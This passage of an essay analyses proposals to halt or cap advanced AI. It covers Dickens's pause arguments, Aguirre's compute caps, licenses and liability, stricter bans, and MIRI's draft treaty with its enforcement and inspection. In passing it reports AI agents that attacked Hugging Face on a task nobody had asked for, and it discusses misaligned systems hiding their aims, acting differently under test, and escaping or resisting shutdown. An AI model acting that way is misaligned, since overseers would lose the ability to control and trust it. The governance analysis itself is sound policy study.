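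Another of Dickens's arguments applies mainly to a company that plans to use up its lead on last-minute safety work. Pausing would certainly lose the company profits, and a rival might build the dangerous system anyway, while continuing would only risk disaster. Dickens doesn't believe that people under so much pressure could judge the risk honestly. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, which supports his argument. Companies did stop some work that summer because of faults they could see, but they would see no such fault in a misaligned system that hid its aims. This weakens the case for the kind of pause that Bostrom finds most attractive.

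Dickens warns against planning to act after AI has transformed society, because nobody knows what that society will be like. The AI Futures Project's story supports his warning. Kokotajlo expects political parties and ideologies to break up and re-form during the 2030s, so the governments that have to maintain the pause in 2036 might have little in common with those that agreed to it in 2030.

The plan's supporters could reply that governments would sign the deal and install the monitoring years before the pause began. A government that wanted to withdraw in 2035 would have to do so openly and lose its new data centers. That is a stronger commitment than a company's promise, and it answers part of Dickens's argument about money and judgment. But the deal wouldn't help governments agree on when AI had reached the limit. Experts already disagreed about whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI, and with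 trillions of dollars at stake they would have more reason to disagree.

Dickens raises a point against his own view. The public already dislikes AI, and if it takes people's jobs, their anger may create more political support for a pause than the money creates opposition to it. He hopes this happens but doesn't think it is a reason to wait. The effect is hard to predict even if the jobs disappear. A generous dividend might calm people, or it might make them depend on AI companies' profits and oppose anything that threatened those profits. Bostrom would also worry about a pause that grew out of public hostility, because he thinks such a pause is more likely to become permanent.

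The two positions may differ less in practice than they seem to. Dickens notes that by the time governments have enough political support and the means to enforce a pause, "as soon as possible" may already mean at human level. Governments that want to stop earlier would have to begin negotiating well before they are sure they need to.

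## Prohibiting full general AI: Aguirre's Keep the Future Human

Aguirre wants governments to forbid full AGI and superintelligence, which he calls closing the Gates. The AI Futures Project would instead let companies build full AGI and then hold AI at that level for about five years. Aguirre thinks full AGI would be too dangerous to have, and that nobody could stop there for long. Under his plan, companies could still build AI tools, including general systems of roughly human ability.

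### Why AI would not stay at human level

Aguirre concedes that society might manage AI that matched typical workers or even experts, including AI that acted on its own, because society already more or less manages many clever people who act on their own. But he gives three reasons why "we won't get to stay at roughly human level."

Developers compete for profit and power, so none of them wants to stop while rivals continue. Users compete too. Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose rivals take advice from AGI, and a military commander whose enemy does the same. Both must use it to keep up, and as the advice keeps proving good, their own part shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead". Finally, AGI could improve itself, since it would by definition be better than people at designing AI. Its owners would only have to ask it to do so, or let it.

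He admits that people could still curtail this runaway, especially if AGI were fairly centralized and the parties in control felt no pressure to race one another. If AGI were widespread and highly autonomous, he thinks the runaway would be nearly impossible to stop.

This looks like a large concession, since a good treaty would try to create those conditions. But Aguirre also argues that no existing institution could house AGI without inviting attack. Rival governments would see an uncontrolled AGI as a threat to everyone and a controlled one as a threat to them, so in either case they would want to steal or destroy it. Centralizing AGI would therefore help only if the countries outside the project trusted the people running it. If countries instead agreed that nobody would build AGI, they would not have to decide who should own it.

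Aguirre also rejects the hope that human-level AI could make its successors safe. He compares people in command of a superintelligence to a fern in command of General Motors. The fern charms a first-grader into looking after it. The first-grader writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on up to the chief executive. Each step might seem to work, but the company would serve the fern only as far as its executives and shareholders happened to care about ferns. The analogy shows how a purpose can get lost over many steps, but it is a little unfair to Carlsmith's proposal, because people, unlike a fern, can check at least some of the safety research that AIs produce.

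The three reasons don't all favor a line just below full AGI. Competition pushes companies past expert-level systems as strongly as it would push them past AGI. The runaway could also start earlier. Aguirre's critical threshold is AI that does AI research as well as human researchers, and a system could reach it while still mediocre at law or medicine. His argument supports hard limits that bind all competitors somewhere below full AGI, but it doesn't establish a specific threshold.

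### Three properties and a license

Aguirre judges which systems are dangerous by three properties. Autonomy is how far a system acts without people directing it, generality is the range of tasks it can do, and intelligence is how well it does them. He thinks the most acute risks come from systems that are high in all three, a combination that only humans had in March 2025. If one is missing, people keep some control over the system. A brilliant general system that only answers questions leaves the decisions to whoever asked. A self-driving car acts alone but can only drive. A personal assistant that handles every kind of errand but isn't very clever can't do much damage.

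Aguirre would put this test into law through licenses, an official count of the computation that AI uses, caps on that computation, and stricter liability for harm. The licenses follow the test most closely.

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on the risk and the use |
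| Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A system is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general system has to match them across a broad range of tasks. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without much oversight, or could easily be adapted to do so. GPT-4 counts as general but neither autonomous nor expert. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, counts as expert but narrow.

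The copies of Claude that rewrote Bun in 11 days would probably be strong in all three. They are general, since even GPT-4 was, and expert by Aguirre's standard, which o3 met in early 2025. Their autonomy is less clear, because Sumner supervised them and changed their instructions when they got in one another's way. But the definition includes systems that someone could easily make autonomous, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face worked for days on something nobody had asked them to do. A leading agent of 2026 therefore belongs in the highest class that Aguirre would still license.

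Aguirre calls that class AGI, and his table would let regulators license it, although he says the Gate to full AGI must stay closed. These positions are compatible only because nobody can yet guarantee that full AGI is safe, so regulators would have to refuse the license. He wants a guarantee to consist of a number, such as the probability of a failure, and a reason to believe it. He hopes that mathematical proof will eventually supply some of these reasons. Programmers can already prove simple things about short programs, and AI may help them prove more about complex systems, such as that a person can always shut one down. Until then, the ban on full AGI depends on regulators rejecting weaker evidence, such as good test results, while companies press them to accept it.

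The plan also leaves general systems near human level in use. Aguirre says hard global limits could keep AI's general capability "to approximately human level", which supporters of the original compromise also want. He moves the line down from superintelligence to full AGI, but governments would still have to enforce it. The lower line gives them a wider safety margin, because a company that overshot it slightly would have AGI rather than superintelligence, and inspectors might still have time to switch it off.

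An AI that did only AI research would be hard to classify. It could be autonomous and expert but narrow, so its developer would only have to register it before training, even though it might start runaway self-improvement. Aguirre partly allows for this by suggesting that regulators forbid systems that can improve themselves autonomously and put some risky specialist systems, such as an expert in virology, in a stricter class. A regulator would need to add AI systems that do AI research to that class.

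The other difficult case is the expert system that only answers questions. Aguirre admits that raising one of the three properties tends to raise the others, and that a very capable general system may be hard to keep passive. He mentions training models to be bad at planning, or to avoid questions about what to do. But anyone with the weights could probably put an ordinary question-answering model in a harness that let it act. A careful regulator might therefore have to treat almost every general expert-level model as autonomous, which would leave very few that counted as safe.

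### Counting computation

The caps require an agreed method for counting compute. Aguirre proposes that a standards body define one and that developers report every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP or running at more than 10^18 FLOP/s. At first, developers could submit good-faith estimates each quarter. Later, the chips would produce a cryptographic record that would be hard to fake.

Aguirre's rule is to count every computation that could have changed the system's output. That includes making the training data, fine-tuning the model and, if the model learned from a larger one, training the larger one. The count goes back through earlier AI systems until the point where a person significantly changed the input. Trial models that people looked at and discarded don't count.

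Read strictly, this rule would slow recursive self-improvement more than the caps alone would. Experiments took up most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If AI had decided which results to keep, those experiments would count toward the final model, and the total could be nearly ten times the compute of the final training run. If an earlier model wrote the training code, that model's training would count too, so the total would grow with each generation. Companies that left their research to AI would reach the cap sooner than those that kept people in charge. They would also have a strong incentive to argue that an engineer's small edit was a significant change, because a significant change would reset the count.

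### The two caps

Aguirre would start with a cap of 10^27 FLOP on the total computation behind any output and a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on how fast a system runs. Under his plan, the US government would ask companies to pause larger training runs. It would also set up its own licensing within about a year and negotiate an agreement with China and other countries that make advanced chips. An international agency could then lower the caps as algorithms improved, or raise them if developers could prove that more powerful systems were safe.

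Much of the enforcement would happen inside the chips. Phones already contain hardware that can lock them remotely if they are stolen, and AI chips could have something similar. A large cluster would need regular permission from a remote authority to keep running. The authority could also check where a chip was by timing its replies. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometers. Because so few companies make these chips, Aguirre thinks governments could do all this without widespread surveillance.

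Aguirre estimates that, for text, 10^20 FLOP/s is enough to run 10,000 to 100,000 copies of a model at human speed, or 100 to 1,000 copies at a hundred times that speed. Models that need less compute could run in larger numbers. The cap would therefore allow an AI workforce the size of a large company's, and the plan would depend on its other rules to keep each copy below full AGI.

A simple cap on a company's computers treats copies serving separate customers like copies working as a team. Aguirre's way of counting solves this problem. Under his rule, copies that don't affect one another's output count separately, while copies that exchange messages count as one system. But it is hard to tell which copies are in touch, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. A meter on a chip measures how much the chip computes, and would not reveal where the results go.

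The two caps also limit how long a team of copies can work without people. A team that ran at the maximum 10^20 FLOP/s and kept building on its own earlier work would reach the 10^27 FLOP total in 116 days, or sooner once its training was included. A person would then have to make a significant change to its input before it could legally continue. This would force companies to involve people periodically, though Aguirre does not present it as a purpose of the caps.

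In March 2025 the training cap was at least ten times what the leading models had needed. By late 2026 that gap had probably narrowed a lot. Huang said OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia units. If each performed 10^15 useful operations a second, they would reach the cap of 10^27 operations in about 116 days, or sooner with many more units. This estimate is rough because it assumes both the units' speed and the length of the run. But if earlier models produced much of the training data, Aguirre's rule could put a model like Astra over the cap even after a shorter run.

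Anthropic may already have been close to the other cap. If each of the 30,000 agents it ran in August 2026 used three to seven chips, as the prices of such work suggest, together they ran at between 0.9 × 10^20 and 2.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Whether they would have exceeded the cap depends on how many of them an inspector counted as one system. The caps would not have restricted companies when Aguirre proposed them, but they could now force the leading companies to cut back, which would give those companies more reason to oppose them.

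### How the caps wear out

Aguirre describes this weakness himself. He cites a study in which the cost of a given level of computer performance fell about 30% a year. In the same study, the computation needed to recognize images equally well fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that rate held for the most capable AI, he writes, a limit on computation would not be useful for very long.

Suppose a training run of 10^27 FLOP costs $1 billion today. After five years at those rates, a developer could match the result with about 10^25 FLOP, costing less than $2 million, which thousands of companies could afford. To keep the same limit on ability, regulators would have to lower the cap about a hundredfold and police many more data centers, some with ordinary consumer hardware.

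Aguirre accepts that regulators may eventually have to stop using computation as their measure and judge systems by what they can do and how dangerous they are. That would bring back the problem of measuring general ability, which the caps were supposed to avoid. The caps can't hold the line permanently, but he values them mainly for the time they would give people to study AI and build institutions, and five years of that would be worth a lot.

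### Liability

New regulation is slow. The European Union's AI Act took effect about three and a half years after it was proposed. Aguirre thinks lawmakers could change liability sooner, because developers are already liable for the damage they do and lawmakers would only have to decide how strict that liability should be.

For systems strong in all three properties, Aguirre wants strict liability, under which a victim doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. American courts apply this standard to explosives. Liability would also be joint and several, so everyone responsible for the system would be liable for the harm and would have to divide the damages among themselves. Executives and directors would be personally liable for gross negligence or deliberate misconduct, and could face criminal charges in the worst cases. A judge could order a company to stop work that endangered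 the public.

A safe harbor would let a developer return to ordinary liability, which requires proof of fault. To qualify, the developer would have to show that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably under control, or that the system used no more than about a tenth of the computation the caps allow. Aguirre hopes that the heads of AI companies, with their own money and freedom at risk, would decide not to build full AGI until they could trust it.

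Liability should work fairly well for accidents that a company can pay for. It works badly for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. Personal liability would worry executives more, but only if they expected a disaster, and most people who build AGI expect it to go well. The safe harbor for small models also covers more capable models every year. If training becomes 2.5 times more efficient each year, then after about two and a half years a developer could match a 10^27 run with 10^26 operations, and could escape strict liability by submitting a credible estimate of its computation. Aguirre agrees that liability is ultimately not the right way to prevent large-scale risks, and he wants it to lead into regulation.

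### Stricter bans

The global compute cap that Miotti and Wasil proposed in 2023 would stop AI much earlier. Their draft Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence starts with a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's, and requires governments to regulate any system above 10^21. It separately bans human-level AI, defined as AI that performs at a human level on many kinds of intellectual task. The ban covers building, owning and using such systems, and applies to armies as well as companies.

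According to Aguirre, OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, so the treaty would have outlawed a product that people were already using. Because the treaty forbids both human-level AI and superintelligence, inspectors would not have to tell them apart. But they would have to decide when a weaker system had become human-level, which is no easier. They would also have to watch very small operations. A single chip that does 10^15 FLOP/s reaches the lower threshold in 12 days, and a hundred such chips reach the upper one in less than four months.

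The treaty's ban on large systems is not meant to be permanent. The parties would review the thresholds at least once a year, and a new international agency could lift the upper one if it found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Stop AI, an American protest group, by contrast, wants governments to destroy every model at least as capable as GPT-4 and never allow another. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) describes its goal as a permanent and binding international ban, which the group hopes to win through nonviolent civil disobedience.

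Stop AI argues correctly that no experiment could ever show that AGI will stay safe forever, but the same is true of every other technology, and people usually settle for evidence that a risk is very small. Aguirre does the same when he asks for a numerical estimate of the risk and a reason to believe it. Stop AI would even require the staff of a new federal agency to believe that nobody can control AGI. Such an agency would be unlikely to notice if that belief turned out to be wrong.

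The group would begin with a limit of 10^25 FLOP and later reduce it to 10^12, which a modern chip performs in a thousandth of a second. It wants to leave room for some specialized tools, but by Aguirre's figures AlphaFold took about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, or 200 million times the lower limit. The group seems to confuse a total number of operations with a number per second, because it compares the limit to the speed of an IBM computer from 2011.

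Outright bans on AGI have little political support so far. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that Stop AI lost momentum after an internal dispute. No prominent American politician backed even a ban on superintelligence until Sanders announced his bill on 3 September 2026, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI released Astra the same day. If Brockman was right that Astra was AGI, a company had already gone through the first of Aguirre's Gates when Congress was starting to debate the second.

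### What people would give up

People who want superintelligence hope it will cure most diseases, reverse aging and provide clean energy, among other things. Aguirre agrees that these three would be mostly good. He concedes that they will take longer without AGI, and he considers this a real loss.

Aguirre answers in Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* that AI tools can supply almost everything else people want, and can speed up medicine too. Many of the most capable systems are narrow ones like AlphaFold, which used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. Developers could also spend half of a limited budget on a general model and half on making it superhuman in one field. Human scientists would direct the work, as they do now. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who thinks GPT-4-generation models could power 20 or 30 years of incredible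 economic growth even if nobody trained a bigger one. In an endorsement on the Keep the Future Human website, Stuart Russell agrees that people can get the enormous benefits they expect from AGI without building it.

Many workers might be better off as well. Aguirre cites economic models in which wages rise as AI takes over parts of jobs, then collapse once it can replace people entirely. Limiting AI to tools would let wages rise while avoiding the collapse. AI companies would bear much of the cost of this limit, since they hope to earn trillions of dollars by replacing workers.

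Aguirre adds that waiting is safer than rushing, because people can build AGI later, once they know how to do it safely, and almost everyone will still benefit. This overstates how many would benefit. At today's death rate, more than 600 million people would die during a ten-year wait, and some of them might have lived if AGI had arrived sooner and gone well. But if the long trials that Bostrom mentions limit how fast medicine advances, good tools might bring cures nearly as soon as AGI would.

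The claim that tools are enough was easier to defend in March 2025, when most AI systems waited for instructions. Companies now pay for agents because they can work for hours without a person approving each step, and the best agents are strong in all three of Aguirre's properties. Under his rules they would need a safety guarantee that nobody can yet give, so a strict regulator would have to withdraw them or make them ask permission much more often. People would lose some of the AI they already use, as well as the cures they hope for. Aguirre also thinks people can probably manage tools as long as they remain about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025, but the leading companies have since gone well beyond that.

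## Halting before human level: MIRI's draft agreement

Aguirre's caps left developers some room above the leading models of early 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit where Yudkowsky has long worked on the dangers of AI, would set the limit below those models. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. The book's website includes a draft treaty.

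*Article I* from If Anyone Builds It would commit each country not to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) and not to "engage in or permit activities that materially advance toward ASI". *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the same source, contrasts this with an existing ban on using lasers designed to blind people, which doesn't stop anyone from testing such a laser or making one by accident. A treaty on superintelligence has to prevent accidents too, since developers might pass the point of no return without noticing.

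In November 2025 Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, of MIRI's technical governance team, published a revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition and invite other countries to join. The team estimates that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would probably gain a couple of years before someone else caught up.

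The agreement defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A court couldn't safely test for that, but the agreement presumes that anyone who trains a model above the computation limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence. A prosecutor would therefore only have to show how much computation the developer used.

### What the agreement would limit

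| Activity | Size | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer submits its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site and can monitor or pause it |
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that existed before the agreement | Above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
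| Keeping AI chips together | More than 16 Nvidia H100s or the equivalent | The chips must be in a declared, monitored facility |

MIRI's draft agreement limits training runs to 10^24 FLOP. A run of that size costs about a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times as much compute for its R1 model. The limit is the same as Miotti and Wasil's and far below Aguirre's.

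People could keep using older models, however large. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released the weights of many of them, so no government could stop their use. The limit on further training is meant to prevent anyone from greatly improving them. A technical body could make exceptions for safety tests, medical technology and self-driving cars.

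Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Sixteen chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. If someone could train a single model on ten such groups of chips in different places, reaching 10^24 would take 73 days. The agreement therefore bans research into training methods that would let developers work outside monitored facilities.

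Inspectors would begin with the largest data centers, which are easy to find because of their size and electricity use. The plan would cover every cluster above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. The smallest covered clusters would take about two years to find, although the draft gives governments only 120 days to declare them all. MIRI also estimates that smugglers have brought 100,000 to a million H100s into China, and sales records may not show where those chips went.

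The agreement would also prohibit or closely supervise research that makes general AI more capable, cheaper to train or harder to monitor. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work, place auditors in some organizations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. The team estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points. A few people with a new idea may need only ordinary computers to pursue it.

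A country that suspected cheating could ask for an inspection at short notice, but the Executive Council would have to agree unanimously. Its first members would be the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. In the book's version, a majority of a 15-member council could approve one. If one power blocked an inspection, the other would still have its inspectors at declared sites and its own intelligence agencies. As a last resort, the agreement allows cyberattacks and military strikes on facilities that are developing superintelligence. That threat might deter a small country, but it would be much less believable between two nuclear powers.

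### Why the limit is so low

MIRI explains that developers can forecast how accurately a larger model will predict text, but not what it will be able to do, and that even these forecasts assume the algorithms and data stay the same. It compares AI developers to people driving through fog toward a cliff, who should brake because they don't know how far away it is. MIRI admits it is gambling that 10^24 FLOP, its own limit, is too little to train a superintelligence.

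We don't know how close AI is to becoming dangerous, but that alone can't justify a particular limit. The same argument would have justified stopping development in 2015, and it could equally support a limit a hundred times lower. The case for stopping now needs some evidence that the danger is near. MIRI offers two pieces of evidence from 2025. Companies said they could no longer rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons, and AI seemed to be speeding up research inside those companies.

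The comparison also leaves out the benefits lost by halting. Scher and his co-authors say that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, but that judgment depends on whether future generations count. In Bostrom's basic model, which leaves them out, a 10% risk is low enough to justify launching superintelligence immediately, unless research is reducing the risk by about a fifth each year.

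MIRI would prefer to limit what AI can do, but inspectors can test a model only once it exists. If abilities rise in jumps, the first model to exceed the limit might exceed it by a wide margin. The agreement cites the transformer as an example of such a jump. By one estimate, it cut the computation needed for a given result about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

Some steps between models are small. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, was only slightly ahead of Opus 4.7. The danger of jumps could therefore justify a less drastic rule than a halt, under which developers take small steps and test each model before training the next. But such a rule would fail if models behaved differently during tests than in use.

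Restricting research is easier to defend. If algorithms improve threefold a year, results that now take 10^24 FLOP would take 10^22 in a little over four years. Anyone with sixteen H100s could then reproduce those results in a week without asking permission. Limits on chips would eventually have to cover consumers' computers, which MIRI's team considers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

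Even an imperfect research ban could help. If it cut the yearly improvement from threefold to 30%, the same hundredfold gain would take over 17 years. However, the ban would do little against a sudden discovery like the transformer, or against a new kind of AI that needs far less computation than current models. It would also hinder safety researchers, who often have to train models or change how others train them.

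Finally, Scher and his co-authors argue that a late stop would be much harder to enforce. Before anyone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors only have to prevent large training runs. Afterwards, they would also have to monitor what every copy of the model was doing, and someone might already have stolen the weights. The longer governments wait, the more chips there will be to find, and some may be in secret state facilities.

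A late stop would sometimes be possible. If only a few companies held the weights, governments could order them to delete the model or switch off its copies, as OpenAI did with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But people could not reverse the mistake if the model had escaped, spread or become powerful enough to resist. An early stop also has irreversible harms, including the deaths that concern Bostrom.

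### If the gap lasts for years

This reasoning depends heavily on the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence being short. MIRI imagined that the agreement would take one or two years to come into force, and that finding the smallest clusters would take about two more years. If governments began negotiating only when AI reached human level and the gap lasted five years, they might finish with a year to spare. A ten-year gap would give them plenty of time. Even with a five-year gap, they would control the largest data centers much earlier, since inspectors would begin with those.

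A long gap would therefore remove much of the reason to hold new models below the level of 2025. Governments could let AI approach human ability, test it at each step and still stop in time. They would also have better AI to use in medicine and safety research while they waited. But human-level AI could do AI research, so inspectors would have to monitor its use however long the gap was.

The case for preparing early is stronger than the case for halting early. Governments need to know where the chips are before they can enforce any limit, and a registry costs much less than a halt. The book's treaty advises against smaller first steps that only keep the option of a halt open, because its drafters doubt that the danger will become much clearer before it is too late. MIRI's *Summary* describes a more gradual path. The United States and China would first start tracking chips and promise not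 to use AI against critical infrastructure, then tell each other about major training runs, and only then negotiate binding limits.

Those early stages might be enough for several years if the gap is long, but they could use up all the time available if it is only a year. Since nobody knows how long the gap is, governments could agree in advance on evidence that would make them move faster, such as a rise in the share of AI research that companies leave to AI.

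Even with a long gap, people will have to stop somewhere below superintelligence for decades if alignment takes that long to solve. The length of the gap mainly affects how far they can safely go first. Dickens would still prefer an early halt, because he expects the profits from human-level AI to make a later one harder to agree on.

### What it would cost

Scher and his co-authors admit that people would lose the benefits of more capable AI. The United States would give up its lead, companies and financial markets would lose money, and inspectors might leak sensitive information. Specialized systems could continue to improve, which would preserve some of the medical and scientific benefits. Any that needed more than 10^24 FLOP would require an exemption.

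MIRI also admits that a government could abuse its power to monitor researchers and control computers. It considers the present course more dangerous, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. This comparison assumes that somebody solves alignment, which MIRI thinks unlikely at the current pace. If its main prediction is right, a superintelligence would endanger its owners too, so nobody could use it to become a dictator. The comparison is still useful for readers who are more optimistic than MIRI about alignment and want to know which course puts freedom at greater risk.

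The agreement can only partly reduce the danger of abuse. Warrants, courts and public reports could protect researchers in a country with independent institutions, but would protect them much less where the government controls the courts. The research ban is more worrying in this respect than the chip controls, because officials would decide which ideas people may publish or teach.

MIRI acknowledges that there is no political will for such an agreement at present, but argues that policies often lack support until a crisis, public pressure or a better understanding of the danger suddenly changes that. The attack on Hugging Face was a modest crisis, and the American government responded that September with an accord that no court can enforce. A more serious incident might produce a stronger response, but governments can't count on one that alarms them into acting without doing so much damage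 that they no longer can.

### Whether it would still work

In November 2025 the team believed the agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence "if implemented today", but warned that progress in AI could make it less effective. The team assumed, among other things, that existing models couldn't do much to advance research toward superintelligence. If so, the agreement could let people run those models freely and focus on stopping new training.

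Progress in 2026 has made that assumption much weaker. If the agreement took effect now, the models behind Anthropic's research agents would count as existing models, and so would GPT-6.2 Astra, despite its "High" rating for self-improvement. The assumption still partly holds, since METR found that AI needs people for the most important contributions.

Prohibited research would still be illegal if an AI did it, but inspectors would have to detect it. Meters can distinguish training from ordinary use fairly well, because chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data. They can't easily distinguish a copy of a model that is helping a customer write a program from one that is looking for a better training algorithm. The agreement requires owners to switch off chips when inspectors can't verify that their use is permitted. If regulators applied that rule strictly to the models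 of 2026, people might lose much of the AI that the agreement promises to let them keep.

Existing models could also improve without further training. The limits cover changes to a model's weights but not better prompts or a better harness, like the one that raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. The agreement allows its technical body to watch for such gains. If they became dangerous, the body would have to restrict how people use models, because lowering the training limits would not affect models that already exist.

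Scher anticipated part of this problem in August 2025, when he said that governments would have to draw the line elsewhere if someone had already trained a dangerous model. An updated agreement could add rules for AI that does AI research, or require companies to withdraw their newest models. The original version would probably still stop much larger training runs, but it is less likely to stop research, and the claim that it would be sufficient depends on its stopping both.

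### How the halt would end

The agreement has no end date. The team suggests that governments could lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of success over several years and experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments would also want strong protection against misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to do the work. They might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

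Critics who prefer a controlled slowdown, like the AI Futures Project's, object that the conditions describe a world in which researchers have solved alignment, without a plan for reaching it. They argue that the halt would deny researchers the more capable models they might need to solve it. Some of these critics also infer from simulated negotiations that long agreements tend to break down. If this one collapsed after 20 years, governments might know little more about safety than when they began.

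Supporters reply that the governing body can revise the limits. If researchers showed that an experiment needed more computation and was safe, the technical body could permit it. If developers produced a convincing safety case for a stronger model, the Executive Council could raise the cap. They add that later officials would know better than anyone does today what evidence to ask for. Some supporters would use the halt to find ways to increase human intelligence, so that smarter people could work on alignment.

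Governments would have a legal way to end the halt, but the reply doesn't show that they would ever have good enough evidence to use it. Researchers might learn little about a superintelligence from a record of success with the models of 2026, so they would eventually have to study something stronger. Once the council began approving stronger models step by step, the halt would become much like the slowdown its critics want. The two sides disagree mainly about how capable AI should be while most of the safety research takes place. MIRI would keep AI weaker because it doubts that anyone can trust a system able to do the hardest parts of that research.

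The voting rules also make the halt easier to keep than to end. Either the United States or China could refuse to raise the limits, even if every other country wanted to. The book's 15-member council could have changed them by majority vote, which would have made it easier both to end the halt when it was safe and to weaken it too soon. Under the 2025 agreement, either power could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large AI clusters and chipmaking equipment before leaving. Neither is likely to do that willingly, so if one lost faith in the halt, it would probably keep its chips and start a race.
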